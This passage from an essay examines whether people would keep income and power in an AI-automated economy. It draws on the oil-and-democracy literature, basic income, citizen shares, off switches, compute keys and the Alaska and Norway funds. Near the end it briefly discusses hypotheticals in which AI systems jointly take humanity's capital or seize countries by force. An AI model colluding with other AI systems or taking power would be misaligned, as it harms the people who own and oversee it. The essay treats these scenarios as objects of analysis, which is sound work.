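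The effect was much weaker in richer countries. Ross calculated that if a country of 20 million people found oil worth $10 billion a year, it would lose 0.93 points with an initial income of $800 a head, but only 0.16 with $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had done no visible harm to democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also tested why oil might have this effect, including the idea that people who pay little tax demand little say in government. When he added the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his analysis, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%, so taxation seems to explain some but not most of the link. Higher taxes went with more democracy a year later, but the connection faded within two or three years. John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, doubted the idea altogether because heavy taxation in the region had provoked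 revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. When Ross accounted for military spending in a separate, smaller sample, the effect of oil shrank by about 6%.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, thought that such studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for the effects of oil. A country may be undemocratic for old reasons unrelated to its oil. They therefore followed countries over time, using records from as early as 1800, and found no sign that resource wealth made them less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on resources, they judged that 8 fitted the theory, 19 showed the opposite and 26 showed no clear pattern. Ross also reported, in a footnote to his own paper, that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he allowed for fixed differences between countries.

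Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil hindered democracy only after that. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it, and five times as often as those with the most oil income per head.

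The size of the effect depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have begun. One standard deviation more oil income lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change began in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. Andersen and Ross think even this is an underestimate, because their method averages over all countries, while other research finds that oil helps dictatorships survive and has no average effect on existing democracies.

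That last finding counts against the pessimists' argument, which is mostly about rich democracies, because oil money does not seem to have ended many of those. It supports the narrower claim that a government with its own source of income can more easily resist becoming democratic. An AI boom could therefore be very bad for people who already live under a dictatorship.

Oil states are also a poor guide to whether the payments would continue. Many of them spend heavily on their populations, and several of the case studies Ross reviews describe this as a way to buy off demands for democracy. Their citizens have often received incomes for decades without having much power. But every country so far has needed human soldiers who will follow orders and officials who will turn up for work, so even the richest oil state has a reason to keep people content.

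### Bargaining while people are still needed

Automation would take time, and workers would have leverage for much of it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although past technologies provoked plenty of it. He expects conflict to begin early, because people react to changes they expect as well as changes that have happened. In the invented example, people would be acting while the expected loss from resistance was still close to 20.

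What people asked for would then matter a great deal. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that a strong and constant threat of revolt makes democracy less likely. People who can always threaten again believe the payments will continue, so the elite can satisfy them with money. This is their explanation for why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state without a real transfer of power. Where the threat was rarer, as in Britain, people could not rely on such promises and held out for the vote.

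A basic income won by workers who can still strike could resemble the bargain behind Germany's welfare state. It would look safe to the workers when they accepted it, but as AI took over their jobs, they would lose the ability to defend it by striking. Germany's welfare state outlived the elite that created it, but the country became a democracy in 1919, when its government still needed workers and soldiers.

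Acemoglu's opinion of basic income fits this history. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is a Bad Idea*, a 2019 newspaper column, he compared it to the bread and circuses of ancient Rome, handouts that calm people without giving them opportunities or a political voice. He also thought it far too expensive, and preferred a better safety net and policies that create good jobs. His concern about political voice would matter more in an economy that AI had made much richer, although cost would matter less.

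Liu adds in *Beyond Redistribution* that the payments could speed up the loss of leverage. If companies know that the state will look after the people they replace, they can automate more aggressively and meet less resistance. Liu accepts that a basic income would help those people, but wants workers to have a say in which jobs companies automate, through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining. Unions and bargaining rights lose their force when strikes do, so workers would have to use them to win something durable before then. Workers could keep an ownership stake even if nobody needed their work, as long as the state enforced their ownership.

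## Ownership shares in place of payments

People who doubt that governments would keep paying a basic income often propose giving citizens capital instead. Unlike a fixed payment, a share in a company gains value as the company grows, and its owner keeps it unless somebody takes it away. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the capital that produces their income.

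### From gifts to off switches

Philanthropy is at the bottom of the scale. Under this arrangement, robot owners would deal only with other owners who give to everyone else. Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. Basic income comes next, and then a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends or services. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets such as company shares, perhaps with limits on selling them. At the top, citizens would own particular machines and hold a device that could shut those machines down.

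| | If a company stops cooperating, citizens can | If the state stops cooperating, citizens can |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Hope that other donors punish it | Hope that the gifts continue |
| Basic income | Vote for tougher taxes or rules | Vote, sue or protest |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Press the state to use its votes as a shareholder | Vote, sue or protest |
| Universal basic capital | Use their own votes, sue or sell | Keep collecting dividends until the state seizes or blocks them |
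| Universal basic capital with off switches | Shut down their machines | Shut down their machines, if the switches still work |

A fund has an advantage over a tax when companies move abroad, because a company owes its shareholders dividends wherever it goes. It offers less protection against a government that no longer responds to its citizens. If Altman's American Equity Fund received 2.5% of every large company's shares each year and kept them, it would own about 40% of each company after twenty years. Whoever ran the government would then have great power over those companies and an income that did not depend on anybody's work, which is the kind of independence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

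Universal basic capital removes the government as middleman, but it also divides shareholder votes among individual citizens. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratically run fund might give citizens more say over companies than millions of separate holdings would. Some shares also carry very little voting power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026), its seven founders were to receive a special class of shares with 50.1% of the votes, while a separate trust would be able to elect or remove most of the board. Even if citizens owned every other share, the founders could win any shareholder vote by voting together.

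Ownership shares would also require a very large fund. At a 4% return, an adult would need $300,000 of assets to receive $12,000 a year. Giving that much to every American adult would take about $77 trillion, and Altman valued all American companies at only $50 trillion in 2021. Unless an AI boom came first, a country would need decades to accumulate these assets, so it would have to start while its people still had leverage.

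### Why not let people buy their own

Anyone who receives a basic income could spend some of it on shares, so Trammell and Ho ask why the state should make that choice for them. One possible reason is that people would save too little or invest badly, having grown up when they could rely on wages and trust the state. Even careful savers might struggle, since $1,200 a year saved at a 5% return would grow to about $40,000 after twenty years, enough to produce $2,000 a year. If capital grew by 20% a year, the same savings would reach about $224,000, and buying one's own stake would look much more realistic.

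Trammell and Ho's second reason is that widespread ownership also protects people other than the owner. They compare it to the American Founders' argument that a citizen's gun also protected the neighbours from oppression. This seems the best reason for the state to step in, because people tend to buy too little of anything that mostly benefits others. If voting shares cost slightly more than non-voting ones, each buyer has a reason to choose the cheaper kind, since one vote changes nothing. A whole population could make that choice to save a few dollars each, and end up with no say in the companies it owned.

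The state may also be able to do some of this more easily than individuals could. Many private companies are open only to large investors, and a state fund can vote its shares as a block without millions of people having to coordinate. A government would also find it easier to have off switches fitted to machines than small shareholders would if each had to ask for them.

### Something to withhold

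Trammell and Ho describe a common explanation for why democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution: employers needed workers who could read and who lived close together in cities, and those workers found it easier to organise strikes. Ordinary shares provide an income but don't give their holders a means of pressure comparable to a strike.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that governments could later withhold any wealth they distribute, so it suggests distributing power as well. Each citizen would receive a unique key to a portion of computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease to others. The computing power would stay idle until its owner agreed to its use, so owners would not have to intervene to stop it, as they would with an off switch. The paper compares this to workers' ability to withhold their labour.

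In the earlier invented example, paying cost the elite 10 a year, and resistance before automation did 40 in damage. If withholding computing power did as much damage, the elite would keep paying as long as the chance of withholding was above one in four.

Refusing to lease out the keys probably would not do so much damage. The passage that proposes them does not explain how much computing power they would cover, or what would stop a company or an army from running chips without them. Citizens would also need new keys as computing power grew. If they began with half of all computing power and the total doubled every year without new keys, they would have less than 2% after five years. One person's refusal would achieve nothing, so people would have to organise, and those who lived on the lease payments could not hold out for long. Strikers have always had the same problems, and unions built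 up strike funds to deal with them.

A hacker who found a flaw in a common off-switch design might be able to shut down hospitals and power stations, and a government could force people to give up their controls. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a bad version would carry immense risks. They include it mainly to show how far control over capital could go.

### Alaska and Norway

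Alaska started its Permanent Fund in 1977 with $734,000 of oil money and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund's value at $91.9 billion. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but an ordinary law sets the dividend formula.

After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, and residents received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not guarantee the payment, because the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018. Mike Dunleavy won after promising to restore the full dividend and repay what people had missed, but the legislature would not fund all of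 this. By then it was using the fund's earnings to pay for much of the state government.

Alaska's legislature set the 2026 dividend at $1,000, and nearly 600,000 people were due to receive it along with $200 for energy costs, according to a notice from the governor's office, *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but inflation has since cut the value of that sum by more than two thirds. Keithley, who campaigns against the cuts, estimates in *The Friday column* (2026) that the formula still in law would have paid roughly $3,900.

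The Alaska Permanent Fund's latest transfer to the state was $3.8 billion, or more than $6,000 for each person who gets a dividend. Residents benefit from the public services this money pays for, and the state has no income tax. But cutting everyone's dividend by the same amount hurts poor families most.

As an optimist about basic income would expect, Alaska's voters elected a rival who promised to restore the dividend. It still didn't come back in full, because schools and other services were competing for the same funds. This happened while the state still held elections and needed workers. The fund's principal, which the legislature cannot spend without a constitutional amendment, has lasted much better than the dividend.

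Norway's fund pays for public services and gives nobody a personal dividend. Under a guideline parliament adopted in 2001, the government should normally spend no more than the fund's expected return. In 2016 that meant up to 4% of the fund a year, though governments rarely used more than 3%, according to The Nordic Page's *New Record in Oil Money Spending in Norway* (2016). The limit is now 3%. During the pandemic the government planned to spend 4.2% instead of 2.6%, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway to Double Oil Money Spending and Expects Economic Slow Down* (2020).

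Spending has since come back under the limit. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Plans to Spend $63.6 Billion from Wealth Fund in 2027* (2026) values the fund at $2.3 trillion, so the planned withdrawal is about 2.8%. That is roughly $11,400 for each of 5.6 million Norwegians, almost as much as the $12,000 basic income.

Norway's parliament could drop the fund's spending guideline at any time. The guideline has probably lasted because most parties support it and it allows extra spending in a crisis. Norway's government also still needs its people's work and taxes. The fund invests abroad, so it relies on foreign governments too. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, even though Russia legally owned them.

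### Keeping up with the new wealth

In arguing that people could live on capital, Davidson assumes that AI systems would invest it well for them, as venture capitalists already do for their clients. Kulveit replied that an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a list, would have trouble tracking an economy during radical change. Davidson answered that he was not relying on index funds, and that AI advisers would have to be badly misaligned to fail to invest well.

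In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud described a problem that good advice could not fix. Ordinary people who expected AI to be the next big thing could not invest directly in private companies such as Anthropic, although bigger investors could, and nobody had set out to exclude them. When the same point came up in the exchange with Davidson, another participant objected that rules limiting who can invest would shut out AI systems too, so the rules gave AI no advantage over people. Davidson thought the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who were allowed to invest.

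Anthropic's stock market listing has since let the public buy its shares. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the offering was the biggest ever. The company planned to offer up to 20% of the shares on sale to ordinary investors, compared with the usual 5% to 10%. Randall (2026) describes the listing in *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* as the first time individuals could invest in frontier AI, but they could already buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. OpenAI is still private, and EconoTimes (2026) reports in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* that its listing has been delayed.

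Small investors could buy into Anthropic only after earlier investors had made the gains from the years when the company was small. International Business Times' *Anthropic's $81 Billion IPO Could Make Early Investors Billions* (2026) puts the sale at $81 billion, so small investors bought at most about $16 billion of shares in a company valued at more than $1 trillion. They can now buy more on the open market, but they have missed those early gains. Many index funds will buy even later. The S&P 500, the most widely followed American index, admits only companies that have traded for at least 12 months. If new companies doubled in value every year, a fund tracking that index would miss at least one doubling of each one. Kulveit's worry about index funds is therefore better supported than the complaint that ordinary people cannot invest at all.

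### Owners in name

Kulveit also argued that property rights rest on the state, and that this would matter more once people lived on capital. Davidson asked why, since property already depends entirely on the state. The reply was that workers who lose their savings can still live on their wages. Pensioners who lose their pensions may starve, and everyone is in their position once labour has no value. Bad luck or fraud could ruin people as thoroughly as confiscation, which is a good argument for limiting how much of their capital they can sell or borrow against.

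*Dos Capital* includes harsher doubts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, compares asserting property rights against it to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving the card at the sea. Mowshowitz adds that AI systems would struggle to do business without owning property, but would end up with all the capital if allowed to own it. They might then agree to take what humans owned while respecting one another's claims. Davidson would reply that well-aligned AI would not do this, so this part of the dispute is about alignment.

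Kulveit's last argument applies even if AI is not hostile. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, traces back to officials who collected customs for medieval kings. Those kings had a large say in what the officials collected and could spend the money. The present king has almost no say over taxes or spending, though officials still collect the taxes in his name. Citizens could likewise remain the legal owners of an AI economy that they no longer directed.

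A critic in the same discussion objected that kings lost power through force or the fear of it, not gradually. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded, rebels overthrew James II, and Louis XVI was guillotined. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to the others. On this reading, the modern equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the rest surrendering, which is much closer to an ordinary AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

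The objection works less well against Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy. Aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet they mostly missed the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Many landowners did well from coal and city property for much of the nineteenth century, so Duvenaud's belief that aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms is too simple. But cheap imported grain and inheritance taxes later broke up many estates without a revolution. Citizens' shares could likewise lose their importance if new wealth arose in companies the citizens did not own.

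Shares are still harder for a government to take away than cash payments, because rich investors want the state to protect shares too. A government can cut a basic income without touching anybody's property, but cancelling shares of the same kind that the rich own would frighten other investors. That protection is weaker if citizens hold a special class of shares, since the government could change the rules for that class alone. Either way, citizens would still need the state to enforce their claims, and a government with automated police could protect a few thousand large owners while ignoring everyone else.
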